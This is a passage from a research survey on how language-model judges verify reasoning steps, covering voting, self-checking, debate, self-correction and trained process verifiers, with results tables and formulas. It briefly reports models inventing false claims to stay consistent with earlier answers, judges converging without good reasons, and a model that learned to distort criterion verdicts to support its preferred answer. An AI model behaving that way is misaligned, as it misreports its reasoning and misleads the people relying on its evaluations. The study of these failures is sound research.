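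| Judge | Whole solution | Premises | Forward blocks | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95, 190 | 120, 162 | 141, 183 | 141, 182 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 136, 180 | 142, 145 | 147, 188 | 159, 175 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 167, 153 | 161, 160 | 165, 184 | 167, 184 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 142, 182 | 132, 172 | 142, 180 | 146, 179 |

PRO and the forward-only method performed almost equally well. With the larger Qwen model, PRO located 12 more errors but also wrongly marked 13 more sound solutions as flawed. With the other three judges, neither count differed by more than four between the methods. In these short arithmetic solutions, errors may become apparent so quickly that there is little to trace back.

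The premise-based procedure of Mukherjee and colleagues does poorly here, and with Llama it does worse on both counts than reading the whole solution. A first-error test does not measure the procedure's main strength, labelling inherited errors, but every false alarm on a sound solution still lowers its score.

PRO did better where errors can spread further. On chains for the arithmetic task Number Triangle Summation, half of them corrupted, the forward-only method was slightly ahead at the smallest size, 99.4 to 98.4, but PRO led 56.5 to 46.6 at the largest. On 450 medical solutions, half with a planted error, PRO located more errors than the forward-only method with all four judges. With Qwen2.5 32B, PRO located 40.0% of the errors and the forward-only method 27.6%, but PRO passed only 71.1% of the sound solutions, compared with 81.8% for the forward-only method. Planted errors were easier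 than natural ones in PERL, so these gains may not carry over to natural errors.

Removing parts of PRO shows which of them matter. With Qwen2.5 32B on the GSM8K solutions, the first-error F1 was:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| All parts | 79.1 |
| No outgoing test | 69.3 |
| No splitting of doubtful blocks | 64.5 |
| No search for the origin | 57.8 |
| None of the three | 68.6 |

Using the outgoing test and the splitting without the search for the origin worked worse than using none of the three. Later steps evidently contain evidence about earlier ones, but a judge that stops at the first sign of an error will often stop at the wrong step.

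## Repeated judgements: voting, self-checking and debate

A judge that points to the wrong step may find the right one on a second reading, and other judges may catch what it missed. Either way, a program has to combine several verdicts into one. As the egg solution showed, a vote on each label can give a different result from a vote on the first-error position. A program can also hold a vote on whether the whole solution is sound. Suppose three judges label a four-step solution, with C for correct and I for incorrect:

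| | Labels, steps 1 to 4 | First error | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | I, C, I, C | 1 | Flawed |
| Judge 2 | C, I, I, C | 2 | Flawed |
| Judge 3 | C, C, C, C | None | Sound |
| Result of the vote | C, C, I, C | Three-way tie | Flawed |

The vote on labels puts the first error at step 3, although no judge did. The vote on the position is a tie, and the vote on the whole solution rejects it without locating an error. Such conflicts arise only when no position gets more than half of the votes. If two of the three judges had named step 2, both would have accepted step 1 and rejected step 2, so the vote on labels would also have put the first error at step 2.

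### Judges that reread their own verdicts

Guo and colleagues vote on the position, but their method, Temporal Consistency, first lets each judge revise its verdict:

1. Five judges read the solution separately. Each returns a first-error position and its reasoning.
2. Each judge receives the problem, the solution and its own previous answer, and returns a new one. It never sees the other judges' answers.
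3. The program finds the most common position and the share of judges that chose it.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the most common position has stayed the same for three rounds in a row and its share hasn't fallen. It stops after ten rounds in any case.

The program stops if step 2 of a solution gets three, four and four of the five votes in successive rounds, but runs another round if it gets three, four and three.

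The rereading prompt presents the previous answer as the work of a "first verifier" that may be wrong, and instructs the judge to check every paragraph as if solving the problem from scratch. The judge is meant to re-examine its earlier verdict on the same steps, whereas a recursive judge uses its earlier labels as premises for the next step.

In one example, Julia has run out of plastic spoons. She buys a package, and her husband gives her five more. The problem asks how many were in her package. The solution's first step, that she had no spoons, is correct. The next step gives the number of new spoons as 5 + 5 = 10, although the size of her package is unknown. Two of three judges rejected the first step as an unsupported assumption, and one rejected the sum, so an ordinary vote would have picked the wrong step. After rereading their answers, all three judges picked the sum.

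The table gives the first-error F1 on ProcessBench, averaged over its four sets of problems. In the debate, each judge read the other judges' reasoning once and then answered again.

| Judge | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
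| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

Self-checking did best with every judge, but the judges that gained most started from very low scores. The table splits the F1 into its two parts to show what changed. Each cell gives the percentage of first errors located and the percentage of sound solutions passed, again averaged over the four sets.

| Judge | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
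|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.7, 74.9 | 56.2, 80.0 | 62.3, 72.2 | 56.9, 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 39.2, 23.5 | 56.5, 44.5 | 55.6, 60.4 | 58.4, 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1, 4.3 | 29.2, 2.9 | 36.6, 3.2 | 28.0, 48.8 |

Self-checking located about as many errors as voting but raised far fewer false alarms. This is surprising, because the rereading prompt tells the judge to report any error, "no matter how minor". Apparently the judges mostly withdrew mistaken objections. Before self-checking, Llama 3.1 8B rejected almost every sound solution, which kept its F1 near zero however many errors it found. After self-checking, it still rejected half of the sound solutions.

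### Unequal numbers of calls

The procedures also used different amounts of computation. The vote took five calls per solution, the debate took ten, and self-checking took between 15 and 50. The main comparison did not include a vote among 15 or 50 judges.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of rounds over which the majority had to be stable before their algorithm stopped, using DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B as the judge. When they required one round, the algorithm always stopped after a single rereading, for a total of ten calls. Debate used the same number of calls, so this setting allows a fairer comparison. Self-checking reached an F1 of 55.1, slightly below debate's 57.6. Its F1 rose to 66.2 when they required two rounds and 67.2 when they required three. Self-checking therefore beat debate because of the extra rounds, at least with this judge.

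More votes alone would probably not have closed the gap. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) took up to 64 votes on each solution and found that the benefit levelled off. Kim and colleagues also gained almost nothing from 50 samples on their corrupted chains. Voting may not account for all of the rise from 29.3 with a single pass to 48.9 with the vote, because the single pass was deterministic while the voting judges sampled their answers.

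### Agreement after debate

Debate raised GPT-4o's share of located errors the most, but it also made the model reject more sound solutions than in a single pass. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a solution correctly calculates a test score as 5 × 0.60 × 5 = 15 points. Two judges accepted it, while a third objected that the order of multiplication was misleading. One of the first two adopted this objection after reading it, so the majority wrongly reported an error. The researchers suggest that wrong objections often come with long, plausible explanations, whereas a judge that finds no error has little to write.

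In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly debate removes disagreement. Seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. On 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the verdicts that changed in that round, 96.3% moved towards the majority of the other judges.

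Before the debate, 16 of the majority's 24 mistakes came with at least one dissenting vote, which could have warned a user. After three rounds of debate, the majority still made 22 mistakes, all of them unanimous. These figures come from fairly easy programs, because Shu had to drop many of the contested ones when a judge's reply contained no readable verdict.

The judges converged even without good arguments. When Shu showed them random verdicts with stock explanations, 89.5% of their changes in verdict followed the random majority. On a set of 280 programs, asking each judge to look again carefully, without showing it any other verdicts, raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%.

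That last result matters for Temporal Consistency, which stops when the majority is stable and its share is not falling. Agreement may grow because judges settle on an answer when they look again, so meeting the stopping rule doesn't show that they have found the mistake. Rereading improved F1 scores on ProcessBench, but a unanimous final round is weaker evidence than five separate judges agreeing from the start.

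### Letting a few objections decide

A judge that accepts a flawed solution has usually just failed to notice the mistake, and most judges may fail in the same way. Suppose each of five judges has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake in a flawed solution and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound one. If the judges err independently, the number of objections needed for a rejection has a large effect:

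| Objections needed | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 2% |
| 3, an ordinary majority | 16% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches fewer mistakes than a single judge, because the judges that miss a mistake outvote those that find it. If one objection is enough to reject a solution, the judges catch most of the mistakes but also reject almost a quarter of the sound solutions.

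Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as any check finds a mistake. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, adding checks steadily improved the balance between catching flawed proofs and passing sound ones, while majority voting hardly changed it.

The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini caught 84.2% of flawed proofs, up from about 68% with a single check. The share of sound proofs it wrongly flagged also rose, from 7.7% to 14.3%.

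Some of those apparent false alarms were correct. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that the dataset labelled correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. They found a critical error in ten and a minor one in six, and judged the objection baseless in the other four. With the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 objections baseless. Rejecting a proof on a single objection is therefore much safer with a strong judge, though the researchers were assessing their own method's output.

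A voting rule can also reject an item after a set number of objections, even if most judges accept it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' Python programs. Most of the models passed over 96% of valid comments but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment after four objections caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Choosing the number four required human labels. The rule also let through more than two-thirds of the invalid comments, so it can't make up for judges that seldom object.

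*Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied debates that ended in a two-to-one split and found that the minority had the correct answer in 25.5% of them. A classifier trained to recognise when the minority was right raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, but a language model that read the debate and decided when to overrule the majority lowered it by 1.37 points.

### Voting on each objection

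All these rules set a threshold for the share of judges who object. A majority rule sets it at one half, while a veto sets it just above zero. Nie and colleagues point out that moving the threshold reduces either missed errors or false alarms but increases the other. To reduce both, they change the question the judges vote on.

OSVerify first has a model search for possible mistakes in the whole solution and in smaller parts of it. Another call then receives the solution with one proposed mistake and decides whether that mistake is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify repeats this check 16 times for each proposed mistake and rejects the solution if the share of checks confirming any one mistake reaches a threshold. In the opening example, the objections to steps 1, 2 and 3 would each get a separate vote, so a judge that had overlooked a mistake would have to consider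 it.

The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the threshold allowed at most 5% of sound ones to fail:

| Test set | 16 votes on the solution | Votes on each objection | With a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Research-level proofs | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On the research-level proofs, OSVerify also did better than voting with the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test solutions, so the false-alarm rate on new solutions could exceed 5%.

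The difference matters most when sound solutions are rare. For each sound solution that passes, a human reviewer has to read, on average,

```
1 + (1 - p) x (1 - c) / (p x (1 - f))
```

solutions, where p is the share of sound solutions, c the share of flawed ones that the program rejects, and f the share of sound ones that it rejects. If one in 20 solutions is sound and f is 0.05, the Putnam results imply 13.3 readings with ordinary voting and 6.9 with votes on each objection.

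Checking objections separately also improved debate. On Hard2Verify, it helped a debate-based verifier catch 80.8% of flawed solutions, up from 71.2%, with no sound solution rejected. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

### Judges that err together

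Even different models can share many of their mistakes. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and on those items no voting rule that follows the judges' agreement could have helped.

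When judges disagree, a program can give less weight to those that tend to repeat one another. Suppose judges A and B always vote the same way and are right 70% of the time, while judge C errs independently and is right 80% of the time. A majority vote always follows A and B, so it is right 70% of the time. The program would do better to follow C, even though C is outvoted in every disagreement.

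Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such dependence with a model from statistical physics. If v(j) is 1 when judge j votes "correct" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

```
exp( sum over judges j of      h(j) x v(j)
   + sum over pairs j < k of   W(j,k) x v(j) x v(k) )
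```

Here h(j) reflects how readily judge j votes "correct", and W(j,k) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "correct" together. The program estimates these numbers from the votes on many items, without the true labels, and then calculates which label is more probable for each item.

If the W values are the same for correct and incorrect items, the best rule is a weighted vote. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. In an extreme case from the paper, every judge votes "correct" half the time whether or not the item is correct, but the judges tend to vote as a block only when it is correct. A lopsided vote then suggests that the item is correct, even if nearly all the votes are for "incorrect". Under a rule that treats the judges as independent, the votes provide no information about whether the item is correct.

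The researchers tested the method with six models as judges on three tasks:

| Task | Majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same W | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a summary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The method's overall accuracy was eight to ten percentage points higher than that of a plain majority vote. This gain doesn't show whether the method raised fewer false alarms or caught more bad items. The method would also need some adaptation for reasoning steps, because Balasubramanian and colleagues treat items as independent, while steps in the same solution often share premises and mistakes.

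Another option is to add a different kind of evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that replacing one vote in an odd-sized panel can change the result only if the majority leads by a single vote. When seven judges assessed computer programs, using a separate verification signal on 16.2% of the programs raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. Shu found that replacing one judge's vote with the result of running some of a program's tests corrected a few majority decisions before the debate but none afterwards, when almost no close votes remained.

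## Models judging and correcting their own reasoning

A model that judges its own solution may also repeat its mistakes, because it may still lack the skill or fact it needed to write the step correctly. If it checks within the same conversation, its mistake is already in its context, and it may continue as if the step were right. It may also prefer text that resembles its own.

To test whether authorship affects a model's judgement, an experimenter has to give different judges the same solutions. Otherwise a model may look lenient towards itself only because its mistakes are hard for any judge to spot.

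### Early work on self-checking

In *Large Language Models Are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had a model check its answer by working backwards to a fact in the question. On the egg problem, a program could hide the 16 and ask how many eggs the ducks lay if the woman earns $18. The model would get 9 + 4 + 3 = 16, which matches the problem, whereas an answer of $16 would give 15. This check can reveal that an answer is wrong, but not which step caused the error.

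*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied what a model does after an early mistake. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. GPT-4, for example, answered that 10733 isn't prime and explained that it equals 3 × 3577. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered no.

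ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. When asked separately about the false claims they had used to support their wrong answers, ChatGPT rejected 67.4% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.0%. The models apparently made most of these claims to stay consistent with the answers they had already given, since missing knowledge can't easily explain them. However, the separate test contained only false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would also have scored well.

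Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures included a claim that it could recognise as false when the claim was presented separately. A judge that writes its label before its explanation could make the same kind of error, using false claims to justify a label it chose too early.

### Experiments that keep the mistake fixed

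Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The *blind spot* compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy with the error in its own response)
               / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

If a model recovers 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to without that prompt.

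The tested models had not written these errors, so the experiment measures the effect of where an error appears in the conversation, not who wrote it. Giving the judge the solution in a new prompt largely avoids this problem, but it helps much less with a model's real mistakes. When Tsui presented models with errors from their own earlier answers as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

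*Chain-of-Verification* is a prompting method meant to make self-checks more independent. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in it, answers those questions separately and then revises the draft. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the method reduced the error rate on the formation energies of materials only from 31.3% to 29.5%, because asking again couldn't supply reference values that the models had not learned.

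The clearest evidence that models are more lenient towards their own errors comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge the same set of wrong answers, all produced by those six models, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a judge's own errors, depending on the judge. A judge that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

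Shared gaps in knowledge or perception probably explain much of this effect. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, which a preference for their own text can't explain. However, the models were judging whole answers, and the effect may differ for steps in a proof. An experimenter could isolate a preference for familiar wording by rewriting a faulty step in another model's style, keeping the error, and checking whether the verdict changes.

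### Comparisons in which the solutions differ

Lu and colleagues compared self-judging with cross-model judging on a larger scale, using 37 models and nine tasks. Their measure, verifier gain, estimates how much accuracy would improve if a program kept drawing solutions until the judge accepted one:

```
verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right
              - share of all solutions that are right
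```

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted solutions are right (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12)), a gain of 22 points. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong solutions, the gain falls to 9 points.

Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those from other model families. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Lu and colleagues also suggest that newer models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

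These results can help in choosing a judge, but they don't isolate the effect of authorship. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any judge. When a strong model judges other families, many of the solutions come from weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes.

Verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on remembered facts. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question. This also fits the explanation that a model has the same gaps when it checks an answer as when it produces one.

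Pandit and colleagues compared verdicts on individual proof steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. Gemini may have favoured its own work, but its mistakes may also have been harder to find, since GPT-5 too caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions.

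In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model trained to judge its own solutions also became better at judging other models' solutions.

### Checking steps without worked examples

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2025), in *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts*, tested a self-check that needs no trained verifier and no examples in the prompt. They start the solver's response with "Step 1:" so that the model numbers its steps. The model then judges each step separately, and a solution passes only if every step does.

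The table shows how two small models judged the same sets of solutions. Each cell gives the percentage of solutions with right answers that the judge passed and the percentage of solutions with wrong answers that it caught.

| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | Immediate verdict | 98.8, 12.7 | 98.7, 1.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Reasoning first | 93.1, 74.7 | 69.2, 29.8 |
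| Phi-3 Mini | Immediate verdict | 96.9, 22.7 | 33.3, 57.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Reasoning first | 90.2, 60.2 | 90.6, 10.2 |

Reasoning first helped greatly with arithmetic, but on the common-sense questions neither prompt did better than guessing.

The researchers then used the checks to choose each next step while the model was solving a problem. Each step's score combined the probability the model gave to the step's wording when writing it with the probability it gave to the verdict when checking it. A mistake the model made confidently therefore got a higher score. Choosing steps this way gave noticeably better answers than solving without the checks, but the benefit disappeared when the program took a majority vote over several complete solutions.

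### From better labels to better answers

Labels can improve an answer only if the solver can use them. Tyen and colleagues found that models could often correct a mistake once someone showed them where it was. Kim and colleagues tested whether model-generated labels are good enough to guide such corrections, comparing one-shot labels with labels from the judge they had trained on the results of their search.

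For ProntoQA, a program negated every step that the judge had labelled false, and the model answered again from the edited solution. For CommonsenseQA, where negating a sentence rarely corrects it, the model rewrote its reasoning using the labels as feedback. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. Qwen3 4B wrote the natural solutions, and Qwen3 8B answered from the corrupted ones.

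| Solutions | No correction | One-shot labels | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, ProntoQA | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| Natural, CommonsenseQA | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| Corrupted, ProntoQA, 3 hops | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted, ProntoQA, 5 hops | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

On 1,000 natural ProntoQA problems, correction with one-shot labels lost 15 right answers, while correction with the trained judge's labels gained 18. On CommonsenseQA, correction gained 8 right answers with one-shot labels and 15 with the trained judge's labels. The model did not rewrite its reasoning without labels in any run, so part of the CommonsenseQA gain may come from having a second attempt.

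The gains were far larger on corrupted solutions. With three hops, the trained judge's labels removed 72% of the wrong answers, compared with about 6% on either set of natural solutions. Errors in the corrupted test are unusually easy to correct because each is a negated statement, which a second negation repairs exactly. A natural error may require a different rule or a new line of argument, which a label doesn't provide. The drop from 0.52 to 0.46 with one-shot labels is within the sampling error for a test with 100 problems. The smaller drop on natural solutions is better evidence of harm because it comes from five runs on 1,000 problems.

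Kim and colleagues note that their methods improve the labels much more than the answers. They suggest that the solver's own reasoning ability limits what it can do with a correct label.

### Rewriting from the first suspect step

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, alternate between checking and rewriting. Their method is called StepCo:

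1. The solver writes a solution in separate steps.
2. A separately trained verifier scores each step, given the problem and the solution up to that point. The score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.
3. The program finds the first step that scores below 0.5 and shows the solver that step and its score. The solver keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until every step passes, for at most five rounds.

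If step 2 of the egg solution scored 0.1, the solver would keep step 1 and rewrite steps 2 to 5, including the correct statement about the price.

To train the verifier, the researchers had a model continue each partial solution in two ways, one aimed at a correct step and one at a mistake or an alternative. They repeated this until every branch reached an answer. A step's target score is the fraction of the answers following it that are right, so three right answers out of four give a score of 0.75. The score therefore measures how often a step leads to a right answer, which can differ from whether the step itself is correct.

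With GPT-4o as the solver, StepCo averaged 94.1% on eight sets of maths problems, compared with 91.7% for picking the best of ten solutions, and used 77.8% fewer tokens. The models tested were from 2024 and did not routinely check their work as they went.

StepCo shares a weakness with recursive labelling. Its verifier scores each step without access to later ones, so a step the solver keeps would get the same score in the next round. If the verifier misses a mistake in step 1, every rewrite will build on that mistake.

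Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured how much the starting point matters when models look for their own first error and rewrite from there. Models succeeded 2.7 times as often when they started rewriting before the first error as when they left that error in place. A panel of three Claude models located the first errors used as the reference. Larger models found the right place more often, and writing the solution one step at a time helped them find it.

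### When the judge rejects a sound step

A false rejection can put a new mistake into the solution if the step is then corrected automatically. Otherwise, it is only a wrong label. Suppose a model correctly writes 16 − 3 = 13 and the judge rejects the step. When told to revise it, the model may change 13 to 12, which would make every later number wrong. On ProntoQA, correcting a wrongly rejected step always makes that step false, because the correction negates a true statement. Wrongly accepting a step leaves the solution unchanged.

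Even a judge that wrongly rejects only 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, will trigger a rewrite of 40% of sound ten-step solutions. Some of those rewrites will still reach the right answer. What matters is how often correction fixes a wrong answer compared with how often it spoils a right one. If p is the solver's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that correction fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

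```
new accuracy = p x (1 - b) + (1 - p) x f
```

Correction helps only if f / b is greater than p / (1 − p). False rejections do more harm when the solver is more accurate, so a solver that is right half the time benefits whenever f exceeds b, but one that is right 90% of the time benefits only if f is more than nine times b.

Wu and colleagues compared StepCo with Self-Correct, in which the model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, where its accuracy before correction was 78.6%. The first two columns are percentages of all questions.

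| Method | Fixed | Spoiled | Final accuracy | f / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepCo | 13.7% | 5.3% | 87.0% | 9.5 |
| Self-Correct | 9.5% | 14.5% | 73.6% | 2.4 |

At this starting accuracy, f / b has to exceed 3.7. Self-Correct fixed 44% of the wrong answers but made 18% of the much larger number of right ones wrong.

In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, models that relied on their own verdicts corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of right answers wrong. If these rates held for every solver, correction would help those with accuracy below 73% and harm the rest. Over successive rounds, the models also recognised fewer of the right answers that were still under review. This is partly a selection effect. An answer leaves the process as soon as the model accepts it, so the right answers that remain include those it has already rejected.

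A more lenient judge causes fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones but leaves more wrong answers uncorrected. When Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers to medical questions over five rounds, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer for between 66.9% and 96.0% of the questions they had initially got wrong, depending on the dataset. StepCo's threshold controls the same trade-off. On 500 problems from MATH, accuracy rose as Wu and colleagues increased the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell slightly as they raised it further and the stricter verifier triggered more rewrites.

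## Verifiers trained to label in sequence, and what their internal states show

Most of the judges discussed so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers also train models specifically to judge steps, and the output format determines whether such a model reads its own earlier verdicts.

### A score for each step or a list of verdicts

Many process reward models score each step separately. In the input format described by *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the same marker follows every step, and the model outputs a score at each one:

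```
problem, step 1, [marker], step 2, [marker], ..., step N, [marker]
```

The marker is identical whether the score is 0.99 or 0.01, so no verdict enters the text. Later scores can still depend on what the model computed at earlier markers, but the model never reads a "correct" label that was based on a score of only 0.51. In this format, the verifier also can't see later steps when it scores a step. *GPRM* (2026) gives its verifier the whole solution for every step, because the usefulness of some steps is clear only from what follows.

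A generative verifier writes its verdicts in words. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained three versions, which would judge the egg solution roughly like this:

```
Outcome only:       No
Verdicts:           correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect, correct. No
Reasoned verdicts:  The problem gives 16 eggs. Correct.
                    16 - 3 is 13, not 12. Incorrect.
                    12 - 4 is 8, but the 12 is wrong. Incorrect.
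                    ... No
```

The final "No" means the solution as a whole is wrong. Each step's verdict stays in the text and becomes part of the input for the next verdict, as in one-shot labelling.

A verifier can be generative without using its earlier labels to judge later steps. The verifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* labels each step, but its probabilities depend only on the problem and the steps so far.

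### Training on given verdicts, running on its own

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives the training labels a low probability. With v*(k) for the training label of step k, the losses are

```
separate scores:   - sum over k of log P(v*(k) | problem, steps 1 to k)
written verdicts:  - sum over k of log P(v*(k) | problem, all steps,

v*(1) to v*(k-1))
```

For reasoned verdicts, the loss also covers the words of the reasoning, and the model reads its earlier reasoning too.

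Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict on the egg solution a probability of 0.9 at step 1, 0.4 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 3. These steps add −(log 0.9 + log 0.4 + log 0.8) = 1.24 to the loss. The 0.8 assumes that step 2 has already been labelled "incorrect", its true label. In use, the verifier would probably label step 2 "correct", and its probability for step 3 could then be quite different. Classifier chains trained on true labels have the same mismatch between training and use.

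Reinforcement learning can remove the mismatch, because the model then learns from text it wrote itself. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier writes its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the solution. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a wrong step label is not penalized if the verdict is right.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) shows the danger in a related task, where a model gives verdicts on separate criteria before stating which answer it prefers. When the model was trained without a reward for the criterion verdicts, its final preferences improved but its accuracy on the criteria dropped sharply. It had learned to distort the criterion verdicts to support its preference.

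### Making training labels by vote

Rahman and colleagues produced their training data without human labels or reference answers:

1. Qwen2.5 14B writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems.
2. Qwen3 32B checks each solution 16 times, with reasoning and a verdict for every step.
3. A program takes a majority vote on each step.
4. The program picks at random one check whose verdicts all match the vote and uses it as the training example.

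The last stage can fail if no check matches the vote, as in the earlier example with three judges. This must have been rare, since about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions remained after filtering.

The researchers assessed the labels by marking 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. A single check matched their marks on 76% of steps, and the vote matched them on 89%. Voting helped far more here than for the small judges Kim and colleagues tested.

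The votes on one step come from separate samples, but within each sample the verdict on step 5 follows the verdict on step 4. A worked example in the prompt shows how this can go wrong. A solution to a savings problem miscalculates 1.0175^20 as 1.41907 in step 4, when it is 1.41478. In step 5 it divides 60,000 by 1.41907 and gets 42,354. The example correctly rejects step 5, but the only reason it gives is that the error in step 4 "has propagated to this step". Step 5 also contains a division error that the example doesn't mention, since 60,000 / 1.41907 is 42,281.

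The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 14B on the results. The table gives its first-error F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training labels | Verdicts | Reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

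Before training, the same model scored 52.2. The outcome-only verifier isn't in the table because it can't identify which step is wrong. Labels from the vote on each step worked slightly better than labels made with the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checking model given the answer focuses on the outcome, so it accepts faulty steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in those that don't.

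Writing out the reasoning lowered the score in every row, but it helped when the verifier's final verdict was the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter solver. Averaged over three sets of competition problems, the solver's accuracy was 33.5% with the outcome-only verifier, 34.0% with verdicts alone and 41.1% with reasoned verdicts. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's table of results with one answer per problem implies 42.0% for verdicts alone and 45.1% for reasoned verdicts, and because two of the three sets have only 30 problems each.

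Rahman and colleagues suggest that the final verdict already reflects the step verdicts, since the verifier writes it after them. But adding step verdicts without reasoning improved on the outcome-only verifier by only half a point, so the reasoning seems to matter more than the step verdicts.

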